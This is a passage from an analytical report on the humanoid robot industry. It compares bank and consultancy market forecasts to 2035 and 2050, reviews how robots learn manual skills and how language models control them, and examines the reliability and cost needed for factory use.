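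If makers ship about 45,000 humanoids in 2026, roughly double the number for the first half, and shipments then grow at that rate of 38% a year, they would reach about 800,000 in 2035. Interact Analysis forecasts a little over 700,000. IFR expects factories to install 806,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2029. Even with unusually fast growth, humanoids would take until the mid-2030s to match the yearly numbers of industrial robots, which factories have used since 1961. Humanoids would be a large new industry by then, but they would replace only a small part of the world's manual labour.

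Robots could arrive late and still become a large market. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the American start-up Weave Robotics, calls humanoids the right idea with inadequate technology and compares them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Handheld computers later succeeded as smartphones, which people now carry everywhere.

### Software copies itself and robots don't

Even if robots succeed, language models could still grow faster. A company can offer a better language model to all its customers on the same day, through phones and computers they already own, but it has to build, ship and maintain every unit of a better robot. Brooks writes in his August essay that extra copies of software cost nothing to manufacture "if the machines already exist".

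Physical products also have a minimum price. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, quotes Brooks's guess that machines doing real lifting are about four times as large as they need to be. On that basis the price might eventually fall fourfold, far less than the tenfold drop in Todd's calculation. It could fall further, because makers can also cut the cost of each kilogram without shrinking the robot. The average price of a humanoid has already fallen by about a fifth in a year. But a motor always needs metal and a factory, so no learning rate will make it as cheap to reproduce as a file.

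Brooks's condition about existing machines matters for language models too. Every answer uses chips and electricity, and Brooks writes that training new models costs billions of dollars and requires massive data centres. Robots also benefit partly from free copying. If one robot learns to fold shirts, its maker can send that skill to every compatible robot already in use, and only the bodies have to be built one at a time.

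A high cost per copy does not keep an industry small either. Carmakers have to assemble every car they sell, and theirs is one of the world's largest industries. The copying argument is therefore mainly an argument against the strong forecast that robots will overtake language models. It is most persuasive for revenue over the next decade or so and weaker for economic growth. Because software is cheap to copy, rival firms can undercut one another, so even a very useful program may earn its maker little, while a robot that fills a vacant job adds to output whatever its maker earns.

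## How the market forecasts are built and why they differ so much

Forecasts of the 2035 market for humanoid robots range from $15 billion, by the market-research firm Interact Analysis, to $750 billion. *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024), a Goldman Sachs forecast now almost three years old, puts the figure at $38 billion. In January 2026 Barclays forecast $200 billion "under the most optimistic scenarios", and *AI gets physical* (Wright, 2026) reports the bottom of the bank's range as $30 billion. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) has a baseline of $300 billion and an optimistic case of $750 billion.

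The table below also includes longer-range forecasts. The forecast from Berg Insight, which studies connected devices, runs to 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). In May 2025, Morgan Stanley published a forecast for 2050. It raised that forecast a year later, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

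| Forecaster | Published | Year forecast | Robots sold that year | Revenue that year | Revenue per robot | Forecaster's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | 2035 | over 700,000 | $15 billion | $21,000 | Sells market reports |
| Goldman Sachs | January 2024 | 2035 | 1.4 million | $38 billion | $27,000 | Seeks business from the companies it covers |
| Barclays | January 2026 | 2035 | – | $30–200 billion | – | Investment bank with clients in the sector |
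| Roland Berger, baseline | April 2026 | 2035 | 10 million | $300 billion | $30,000 | Advises companies on entering the market |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | April 2026 | 2035 | 30 million | $750 billion | $25,000 | As above |
| Berg Insight | September 2026 | 2040 | 26 million | $554 billion | $21,000 | Sells market reports |
| Roland Berger, both cases | April 2026 | 2050 | 100–200 million | $2–4 trillion | $20,000 | As above |
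| Morgan Stanley | May 2025 | 2050 | – (1 billion in use) | $5 trillion | – | Publishes target prices for robot shares |
| Morgan Stanley, via CnTechPost | May 2026 | 2050 | – (1 billion in use) | $7.5 trillion | – | As above |

The forecasters nearly agree on price. The 2035 forecasts that give both revenue and the number of robots all imply revenue of $21,000 to $30,000 per robot. But forecasts of the number of robots differ more than fortyfold. So the forecasters disagree almost entirely about how many robots customers will find worth buying, which depends on what the robots can do.

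Because growth compounds, a forecaster who expects somewhat faster growth each year ends up with a market many times larger. Starting from about 50,000 robots in 2026, sales would have to grow 34% a year to reach Interact Analysis's figure for 2035, 45% a year to reach Goldman's, and 80% a year to reach Roland Berger's baseline. To reach Roland Berger's optimistic case, sales would have to double every year for nine years.

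### Starting from wages

Some analysts work from the top down, starting with the value of the labour that robots might replace. *$25 trillion in revenue*, in which Maliarenko relays a Barron's article, reports that Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley multiplied the world's 4 billion workers by $10,000 each to get $40 trillion, about a third of the world's yearly output. Jonas expects all kinds of robots together to bring in $25 trillion by 2050, more than half of it from humanoids and robotaxis.

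The $40 trillion is a very loose upper limit, because it includes desk jobs and because employers will buy robots only if the robots cost less than workers. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts five years and does all the work of someone paid $10,000 a year. Its maker receives $4,000 a year for labour that used to cost $10,000. If robots did every job on earth on those terms, their makers would receive $16 trillion a year, well below Jonas's $25 trillion. Repairs and software subscriptions would add to that revenue, but buyers would still have to save money overall.

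In April 2025 Interact Analysis took a more careful approach, counting full-time jobs by sector and country and assessing which tasks a humanoid could take over. It judged about 4 million of the roughly 15 million American manufacturing jobs (27%) to be directly replaceable. It applied the same method to warehouses, services and households, and estimated a worldwide potential of 25 million robots and $2 trillion a year.

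In the same article, Interact Analysis forecast sales of just over 40,000 robots and $2 billion for 2032, a thousandth of the potential revenue. Analysts call potential revenue the total addressable market, meaning what sellers would earn if every suitable customer bought. But they use the term loosely, and Goldman applies it to its $38 billion forecast of actual sales. The "market size" in a headline can therefore be either potential revenue or forecast sales, which can differ by a factor of a thousand.

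### Starting from robots

Bottom-up forecasters estimate how many robots customers will buy, multiply by a price, and allow for robots that wear out. Du and Isayama began with the cost of parts, which they thought had fallen about 40% in a year, to $150,000 for an advanced robot. They then estimated when a robot's output would repay its price. To check demand, they assumed humanoids would take 5% to 15% of the jobs in car making and in hazardous work such as mining, which gave 1.1 million to 3.5 million robots.

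Those 3.5 million robots are the total at work, while the forecast of 1.4 million is for new robots each year. Goldman assumes that a humanoid lasts five years, so keeping 3.5 million at work takes only 700,000 new ones a year. Some of the other 700,000 could be first purchases while the fleet is still growing. But Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) also forecasts that consumers will buy more than a million robots a year in just over a decade. The forecast for 2035 therefore depends heavily on homes, where robots are furthest from being useful.

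Goldman's repayment estimate is also optimistic, because it is based on a robot twice as efficient as a human worker. At half human speed, which is what UBTech's founder reports, a robot working 24 hours a day would do the work of only one and a half people on eight-hour shifts.

Roland Berger's optimistic case of $750 billion is higher than its own price forecasts can account for. The firm expects advanced humanoids to cost $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035 and small entry-level ones $8,000 to $10,000. Its totals for parts imply sales of about 15 million of each. Even at the top of both price ranges, those sales would bring in $600 billion, so the remaining $150 billion would have to come from something other than robot sales at the listed prices.

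Roland Berger's margins also look too high. It puts parts at $223 billion and assembly, including overhead, energy and labour, at $113 billion, which leaves more than half of the $750 billion for the companies that sell the robots. Unitree earns a gross margin of about 60%, according to the Morgan Stanley note that CnTechPost reported, but it sells thousands of robots a year, mostly for research and shows. In a market of 30 million robots, rivals would undercut one another. With margins of 15% to 20%, the same robots would bring in about $400 billion. After visiting Shenzhen, Morgan Stanley's analysts warned of excessive competition in the near term and too many factories later.

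Roland Berger's baseline forecast of a million robots sold in 2030 is hard to reconcile with its own engineering assessment. It expects hardware designs to settle around 2028 or 2029 and suppliers to mature after that. It also says that robots need another five to ten years to cope with open-ended surroundings, and that advanced hands now last less than a year in heavy use.

### A billion robots and the car industry

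Morgan Stanley expects more than a billion humanoids to be in use by 2050. Keeping a billion in use takes 100 million new robots a year if each lasts ten years, or 200 million if each lasts five, as Goldman assumes. Roland Berger gives the same range for 2050. Carmakers build about 90 million cars a year, so robot makers would have to build roughly one to two robots for every car.

Robots weigh far less than cars, so metal wouldn't limit production, but precision parts would be harder to supply. Roland Berger counts 25 to 35 actuators in each robot, so making 200 million robots a year would take around 6 billion actuators.

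Going from 50,000 robots in 2026 to 100 million in 2050 would require growth of about 37% a year for 24 years. SpaceX has increased Falcon 9 launches at roughly that rate, but for only eight years. Morgan Stanley also expects a slow start, so growth in later years would have to exceed 37%.

Deutsche Bank is far more cautious about that period. It expects shipments of about 700,500 humanoids in 2030 and 7 million in 2050, according to GMT8 Press. If each robot lasted five to ten years, shipments of 7 million a year would sustain a fleet of 35 million to 70 million, at most 7% of Morgan Stanley's billion. Yet Deutsche Bank is more optimistic than most about 2030, for which IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts a little over 510,000 shipments. Deutsche Bank expects shipments to reach Interact Analysis's 2035 figure five years sooner, and then to grow by only about 12%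 a year. Its analysts evidently expect demand to level off, whereas Morgan Stanley's expect it to grow rapidly.

Morgan Stanley's own total is uncertain too. Within a year, the bank raised its forecast of 2050 revenue from $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion but kept its estimate of a billion robots in use, 302.3 million of them in China. In 2025 it expected a humanoid to cost about $50,000 in rich countries by 2050 and as little as $15,000 in poorer ones. Even if every buyer paid $50,000, revenue of $7.5 trillion would require sales of 150 million robots that year. This is possible if robots wear out quickly or the fleet is still growing fast. But most of the robots would be outside rich countries, so the average price would be lower and even more would have to be sold.

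A more likely explanation is that the bank changed what it counts. Its 2025 summary includes repair, maintenance and supply chains in the $5 trillion in one sentence and adds them to it in another. Either way, the extra $2.5 trillion doesn't come from a change in how many robots the bank expects people to use.

### Top scenarios and shaky starting points

Barclays' $200 billion figure shows how the top of a range can become the forecast. The bank's press release attached it to the most optimistic scenarios. But in a Barclays (2026) podcast from around the same time, the report's lead analyst, Zornitsa Todorova, said the market "can easily reach" that figure. A summary of the bank's yearly investment study in *Robots roll out, economies rewire* (Fiotakis, Keller and Todorova, 2026) has the heading "Humanoids forecast to become a $200bn market by 2035", with no mention of scenarios. Press accounts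 also differ on the low end of the range. Wright gives $30 billion, and Quinn, in *"Physical AI" Market Tipped to Hit $200Bn by 2035*, gives at least $40 billion.

Fiotakis and colleagues also expect up to 24 million humanoids in China's workforce by 2035, about 4% of its labour force, which gives a rough idea of how many robots Barclays has in mind. If output grew by about 80% a year, nearly half of all the robots made by the end of 2035 would be built that year, so makers would have to build around 11 million in 2035 to reach 24 million. This would be about fifteen times Interact Analysis's figure, even if every robot in the world went to China.

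Forecasters also disagree about the current size of the market. Barclays puts it at $2–3 billion, with about 15,000 robots installed in 2025, while IDC's revenue figure for that year is only about $440 million. Barclays' figures work out at more than $130,000 a robot, over four times the average price in IDC's data, though they may include services and development contracts. Applying Barclays' growth to IDC's smaller base gives a much smaller future market.

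Berg Insight appears to have misdated its starting figure. Its announcement has humanoid shipments growing from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, at 63.7% a year. Growth at that rate would take 15 years, so the 16,000 probably belongs to 2025. On every available count, makers had shipped more than 16,000 humanoids by June 2026.

### What a run of low forecasts proves

Forecasts for the near term have mostly been too low. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese humanoid shipments in 2026 from 14,000 to 28,000, and then to 50,000 in June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*, which relays a CNBC report. The count covers only sales to outside customers, not prototypes or robots that makers use themselves. The bank has also raised its forecasts for later years. Its figure for China in 2030 rose from 262,000 robots in January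 (tech360.tv, 2026) to 446,000 by June.

Morgan Stanley's estimate of China's revenue in 2030 has changed even more. It was $1.64 billion in Shenzhen Daily's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list* and $3.4 billion by mid-2025, according to huabinoliver's *Over 700,000 companies compete in China’s robotics market*. It is now $15 billion, as much as Interact Analysis expects the whole world to earn in 2035.

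Interact Analysis also seems to have forecast too low, since the 40,000 shipments it predicted in 2025 for 2032 will probably be reached in 2026. Goldman raised its 2035 revenue forecast from $6 billion to $38 billion within a year, but its shipment forecast for 2026 wasn't too low. In February, before Morgan Stanley moved its forecast to 50,000, Goldman maintained its forecast of 51,000 shipments worldwide in 2026 and 76,000 in 2027, according to Deep News' *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"* (2026).

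Morgan Stanley's forecast of 14,000 for 2026 was barely above the roughly 12,000 the bank later counted for 2025, so the first doubling partly corrected an outdated starting point. All three figures are one bank's forecasts for the same year, so they reflect a single misjudgement corrected in stages.

Still, the record shows that Chinese factories can expand faster than analysts thought and that there are buyers for robots that can't yet do much. This is evidence against the lowest forecasts for 2030, and I expect Interact Analysis to raise its 2035 figure again.

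Recent production growth is a much weaker guide to 2035, because the customers will have to be different. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) reports that makers built more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, ten times as many as in 2024. Only about 10% went into real-world work, and most of those projects were small trials that depended on subsidies or on investors with ties to the maker. Laboratories, data-collection centres and event companies can buy tens of thousands of robots a year, but they won't buy millions.

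Morgan Stanley's June note relies on this change of customers. According to Wallstreetcn's *行业跨入“早期商业化”阶段* (2026), the bank expects half-size models, used mainly for entertainment, data collection and government projects, to make up about 70% of shipments in 2026. It expects full-size robots to reach about 50% of shipments in 2027 and 70% in 2028 as their handling skills improve. Its optimism is based partly on an order from State Grid, China's state-owned power company, which is spending 6.8 billion yuan (about $940 million) on 8,500 robots, only 500 of them humanoids. The bank also raised its target prices for leading robot shares by more than 70% in the note.

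Analysts have been too pessimistic about how many robots companies would sell but, so far, too optimistic about how soon the robots would pay for themselves. In 2024 Goldman expected humanoids in factories to reach that point between 2024 and 2027. Most factory projects were still trials at the end of 2025, and Interact Analysis doesn't expect large-scale commercial use before 2032. The forecasts for 2035 depend mostly on when robots will start to pay for themselves.

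### Robots and language models by revenue

Morgan Stanley expects China's humanoid market to be worth $2 billion in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) at about $50 billion at the end of November. *AI wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic together at $100 billion by July, about fifty times Morgan Stanley's forecast for humanoids in China.

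The lower forecasts for 2035, $15 billion from Interact Analysis and $38 billion from Goldman, are both less than OpenAI already earns. Only Barclays's top scenario and Roland Berger's two cases exceed $100 billion, and even then robots would earn more than language models only if language model revenue stopped growing.

Morgan Stanley forecasts that the Chinese market will grow from $2 billion in 2026 to $15 billion in 2030, or about 65% a year. If that pace continued, it would pass $100 billion in 2034, eight years after OpenAI and Anthropic did.

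## Whether robots can learn general manual work

To pay for themselves in millions of workplaces, robots must learn each new job quickly and then do it almost without fail. Some robots are already very reliable at one narrow job, and others have begun to attempt many jobs, but no published result shows a robot that can do many jobs very reliably.

### From camera images to joint movements

A robot foundation model takes in camera images, the current angles of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". It outputs a series of target angles for each joint over a short period, often about a second. For a two-armed robot with 14 joints that accepts 50 commands a second, one second of movement is a list of 700 numbers. The robot carries out some or all of the list, the cameras take new pictures, and the model computes the next list.

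Developers give the network recordings of successful attempts instead of writing rules for what a cup looks like or where to hold it. Training software then adjusts the network until its output comes close to the recorded movements. Most developers start with a network that already links images to words, so it can tell a cup from a bowl before it learns to move anything.

*Where Autonomy Works*, another Epoch AI report (Rivière and Denain, 2026), describes two other starting points. 1X, which makes a household humanoid called Neo, derives the robot's movements from a network that generates video, while Skild AI trains first in simulation on many different robot bodies. All these developers are betting that broad training works better than training from scratch on each task. The Toyota Research Institute tested this with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. After some extra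 training on each task, the broadly trained network did at least as well on nearly all of them as networks trained only on that task.

Engineers call that extra training fine-tuning, and the best systems for hard jobs still need it. This limits how general the robots are, because a customer who has to supply recordings of every new job can't simply switch the robot from one job to another.

A network that plans one second at a time also needs a way to keep track of a longer job. Google DeepMind uses a separate planning model for this, and has also built reasoning into the movement model itself. To sort laundry by colour, for example, the movement model first generates a plan in words (white clothes in the white bin, the rest in the black one) and then the steps, such as picking up the red sweater (Google DeepMind, 2025).

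### Where the training data comes from

Teleoperation gives the most useful data because it records what the network must later produce. Operators repeat each job many times while a computer stores the video and the position of every motor. The work is slow and takes skill. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares it to puppetry in a *Science Robotics* editorial (Goldberg, 2025, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*).

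Robots can learn a surprising amount from a few hours of training data. Benjie Holson, Brooks's colleague at Robust.AI, drew up a list of household challenges for humanoids, including turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. He thought these would require a sense of force, but within months robots from the American start-up Physical Intelligence were doing them with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated what’s possible" with vision and simple grippers.

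Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of recordings for most of the tasks. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, and took about five times as long as a person to use the key. These results count against Brooks's view that robots can't learn such skills without touch data, but they don't show that robots can learn them well enough to be relied on.

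Video of people working is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing cooking, folding and other handling of objects. But video doesn't directly record a finger's position in three dimensions, and computer vision can recover it only roughly. Goldberg doesn't expect a precise method in the foreseeable future.

Simulation can produce unlimited data and works well for teaching robots to walk, fly and do backflips. It works badly for handling objects, because the result depends on friction and on tiny changes of shape where the gripper meets the object. Goldberg's example is that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, whereas a robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off and still arrive. This is largely why a humanoid that dances on stage may be unable to load a dishwasher. *The Reality Gap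 in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the differences between simulated and real robots, still treats simulation as a cheap way to improve robots, provided researchers learn where it goes wrong.

Robots can also learn from their own work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes machines that sort parcels. Over four years they have sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years' worth of data. The company used this data to improve the sorting and then to teach its robots to stack parcels. Most factory robots would produce poor training data because they repeat the same movement, such as welding one joint, all day.

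### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's best-known argument compares the data available to robots with the data behind language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. At 250 words a minute without stopping, 100,000 years of reading would cover about 13 trillion words. The largest set of teleoperation data Goldberg knew of in 2025 held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had taken a little under a year to make. At that pace, collecting as much training data for robots as ChatGPT had would take about 100,000 years.

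Goldberg doesn't believe that date, and he expects general-purpose robots to be common eventually. He uses the number to argue that companies should first put simpler robots to work and let them collect data. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, January 2026) repeats the argument. His advice also describes the business of Ambi Robotics.

The weakest assumption in the arithmetic is that people will keep collecting data at the same pace. The total would pass 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years if it doubled annually, or in five if it grew tenfold annually. If all of the roughly 45,000 humanoids likely to ship in 2026 recorded eight hours of work a day, they would produce 15,000 years of data annually and reach 100,000 years' worth in under seven years.

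Varied training data is harder to get than large amounts of it. Language models learned from text on nearly every subject, whereas Ambi's 22 years of recordings are all of parcels. Robots that did many kinds of work in many places would collect varied data, but nobody can build them yet. Companies would have to get there in stages, each time moving to a job close to one their machines already do.

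Robots may also need far less data than language models did. They start from networks that have already learned from text and images, so the recordings only have to teach movement. Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from about 104 homes and tested it in homes the company had never recorded. The model did nearly as well as one trained on data from the test homes. A later version folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home. Rivière and Denain consider "transfer", the ability to cope with new objects and places, the main bottleneck for robots, so these are among the most encouraging results they found.

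The results also come from tidying and laundry, where a mistake does little harm. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success in folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot often needs more than one try to tidy a bedroom. The evidence suggests that data from a hundred homes is enough for a robot to attempt a familiar chore in a house it hasn't seen before. Nobody has shown how much data a robot needs to do that chore dependably, and Goldberg's comparison can't be used to work it out.

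### Language models at the controls

In autumn 2026 another way around the data gap appeared, when general language models with little or no training as robot controllers proved able to operate robots by writing code. The model receives a camera picture, writes a short program that moves the arm, runs it, checks the next picture and corrects the program. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and the following week an OpenAI robotics employee connected it to a cheap arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the painting after five rounds as astonishingly good.

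Language models rely on other software for fine movement. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained beforehand. A humanoid could not be operated without a trained controller. So language models supply the knowledge of what a job involves, and developers still need movement data, but only for skills that many jobs share, such as walking and reaching.

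The most informative test of this on a humanoid comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the firm gave nine language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, so the test measures whether a model can learn a job and then do it somewhere unfamiliar.

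The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had brought. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time.

The models did much worse at housework. In 90 attempts at putting a dish in a dishwasher, the nine models together got five dishes into the rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine. Piano keys and abacus beads are fixed in place and move in one direction, unlike wet plates and crumpled clothes. The 61% is therefore an average of tasks that are nearly solved and tasks the models almost always fail, and most paid manual work probably includes both kinds. It also comes from a simulator, and simulators are least reliable for handling objects.

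Success rates in trials on real arms are lower but rising quickly. In Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF, two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each, and people check the recordings for collisions and failed grasps. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models soon.

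Networks built specifically for robots are still better at handling objects. In October, four language models competed in a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. They beat the specialised networks at following instructions and judging positions, but all four lost to one of those networks, Paimon, at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it without trouble once the instructions mentioned the handles.

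Since then the language models have improved again. Playground, a firm that evaluates robot software, combines many tests into one rating, on which each 400 points of lead multiplies a system's odds of outscoring a rival by ten. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra about 800 points above π0, the Physical Intelligence model that was best in October 2024, which gives it odds of about 100 to 1. Language models now hold the top two places. The best system's odds of outscoring π0 used to double about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks.

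A system's odds of beating an older rival can rise sharply while both still fail most of the time. On RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots, the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, which implies about three minutes and $11 per attempt.

Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasted another year, the top system would finish nine in ten of these tasks. On the slower two-year trend, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection is based on little evidence, because 281 points of the recent gain came from two models released eight days apart. Both models are also better at robot tasks than their coding ability would predict. Playground suspects that the laboratories have started training them for robot work, but the public results can't confirm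 it. If so, later rounds of such training may bring smaller gains than the first.

Delay is a further problem. A language model has to generate its reasoning before each command, often on a distant computer, and *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, lists this lag among the method's main drawbacks. In the RoboColiseum contest, one set of instruction-following tasks took more than half an hour each on average. That pace is tolerable for painting a bridge but too slow for a conveyor belt, where the next part would have gone by long before the robot finished.

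### Robots in factories, warehouses and laundries

Google DeepMind's specialised models are quicker and have reached a car factory, but they are weak at controlling hands. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists Google DeepMind's own figures for its July 2026 model. A humanoid with many-jointed hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36%, presumably because the threads have to line up first. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and used a dustpan successfully in 32%. A pair of fixed arms with simple two-fingered grippers had a 74% success rate at general picking and placing.

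Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, from tying a bow on a gift box to transferring liquids, and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than its earlier baseline and movement 20% to 30% faster. Even with a 100% improvement on the bulb test, the robot would still fail more than a quarter of the time.

The main result came from Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where the Apollo 2 humanoid, made by the American firm Apptronik, took metal brackets from loose bins in the order the production line needed and put them into the matching containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said the model needed only a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line.

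A few weeks is very fast for factory automation, and that speed matters more to the forecast than the 96% success rate. Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. If the 96% came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could be as low as 80%.

Other companies have published results from longer runs. Most of the results in the table below come from Rivière and Denain, but those for Ambi come from Goldberg and those for Apollo 2 come from 凤凰网科技. A dash means the figure isn't public.

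| Robot and job | Length of run | Success | Speed compared with a person | Help from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure humanoid, turning parcels on a conveyor | one hour, unedited video | about 95% | about a quarter | – |
| Dyna arms, folding napkins | 24 hours, over 850 napkins | 99.4% | about 60% | none |
| Dyna arms, folding towels for laundry customers | three months, over 200,000 towels | 99% passed inspection | – | – |
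| CATL humanoids, plugging connectors into battery packs | – | 99% | about equal | – |
| Apollo 2, sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz | – | 96% | – | – |
| Amazon's Vulcan arm, storing and picking goods | in warehouse use | over 99% (roboticists' estimate) | nearly equal | a worker, in rare cases |
| Ambi machines, sorting parcels | four years, over 100 million parcels | a few drops an hour | – | operators deal with the drops |
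| Loki robots, cleaning offices and campuses | eight-hour shifts for six months | – | about a tenth, for taking out rubbish | remote control in many unusual cases |

Most of these numbers come from the companies that make or use the robots, and companies tend not to publish poor results. Dyna's napkin-folding run shows how unreliable such figures can be. The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. Dyna's comparison with human speed implies that a person would take about a minute per napkin, so either the folds were elaborate or the comparison underestimated human speed.

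The most impressive entry is from CATL, the Chinese battery maker, whose humanoid robots handle connectors on flexible cables. These cables twist and sag, and have always been difficult for robots. The other machines with high success rates handle uniform objects or work in spaces designed around them. Amazon's arm handles an enormous variety of goods, but it can barely move from its place and works in an area closed to people.

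Rivière and Denain estimate that most robots are three to ten times slower than people and argue that working 20 hours a day makes up for it. That isn't quite enough, because a robot working 20 hours matches one person's eight-hour shift only if it is no more than two and a half times slower. The Figure robot, at a quarter of human speed, would do five hours' worth of human work in a day, and a machine ten times slower than a person would do two hours' worth. Dyna's napkin folder would do twelve hours' worth, or one and a half shifts.

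### What reliability a production line needs

Success rates that look high for one movement fall quickly over a whole job. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the robot gets each step right 99% of the time. If failures are independent, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99^20, or about 82%. If each step succeeded only 96% of the time, as the bracket sorting did, that chance would be about 44%. To finish 99% of its jobs without a mistake, the robot would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, or fail about once in 2,000 steps.

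That calculation underestimates a robot that can notice a mistake and try again. With one retry for each step, the 99% robot fails a step only when it misses twice in a row, or once in 10,000 times, and it finishes 99.8% of its jobs. Retrying only helps if the mistake can be undone, so it works for a dropped towel but not for a dropped glass. The robot also has to detect the mistake. When RoboColiseum removed the record of past actions from GPT-6 Astra's input, the model picked up a block and then kept repeating the same failed placement in two of four layouts. With the record, it succeeded in all four.

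A production-line station that handles one part a minute handles 480 in an eight-hour shift. At a 96% success rate, someone has to deal with about 19 failures a shift, and at 99% about five. If one attendant looks after ten such stations, 99% means a failure every ten minutes. At 99.9%, the ten stations together fail about five times a shift, which leaves the attendant time for other work. So 99.9% per operation is a reasonable minimum, and the minimum is higher where one fault stops the entire line. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed estimate that warehouse robots already succeed between 99% and 99.9% of the time.

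Brooks also uses 99.9% as his standard. *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)* (2024) quotes his rule that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after its laboratory demonstration to reach 99.9%, and ten more for each additional nine. The Ember-0 results are improving much faster. Failures fell from 80.4% of attempts to 58.8% in two months, a drop of about 27%. If they kept falling by 27% every two months, they would reach 0.1% in about three and a half years.

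Robots that share one model will probably improve faster than Brooks's rule implies, because an improvement to the model applies to every job at once. But the early failures are the easiest to fix. A robot that can never unfold a shirt has an obvious fault, while one that drops a part once in a thousand tries may do so for a different reason each time.

Tests like Ember-0 can't detect that last stretch of reliability. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would complete all 30 attempts at a task about three times in four, and would then get the same score as a robot that fails a tenth as often. Telling the two apart takes thousands of attempts. The robots that have made that many attempts at work, such as Ambi's parcel sorters and Dyna's towel folders, do narrow jobs.

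## What a robot costs, and what an hour of its work costs

Humanoid robots cost much less in China than elsewhere. Unitree's smallest model, the R1 Air, starts at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300) and its mid-sized G1 at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000), according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. Comparable machines from other countries cost between $30,000 and more than $130,000. Anton van den Hengel, a machine-learning professor at Adelaide University, said in *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026) that a humanoid costs about $5,000 in China and that similar American technology is hard to find even at four to five times that price.

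The prices of the cheapest robots are a poor guide to the price of labour, because these robots are small and can't do heavy work. An employer cares about the cost of a finished job, which depends on how long the robot lasts, how fast it works and how often somebody has to help it.

### Unitree's accounts

The best evidence on prices comes from Unitree, which had to publish audited figures before listing its shares in Shanghai. According to Unitree's listing prospectus (2026), the company sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025 at an average of 166,400 yuan, or about $24,000. This is close to the $25,000 that CnTechPost reported from Morgan Stanley. The average is twice the G1's starting price, so many customers must be paying for larger or better-equipped robots.

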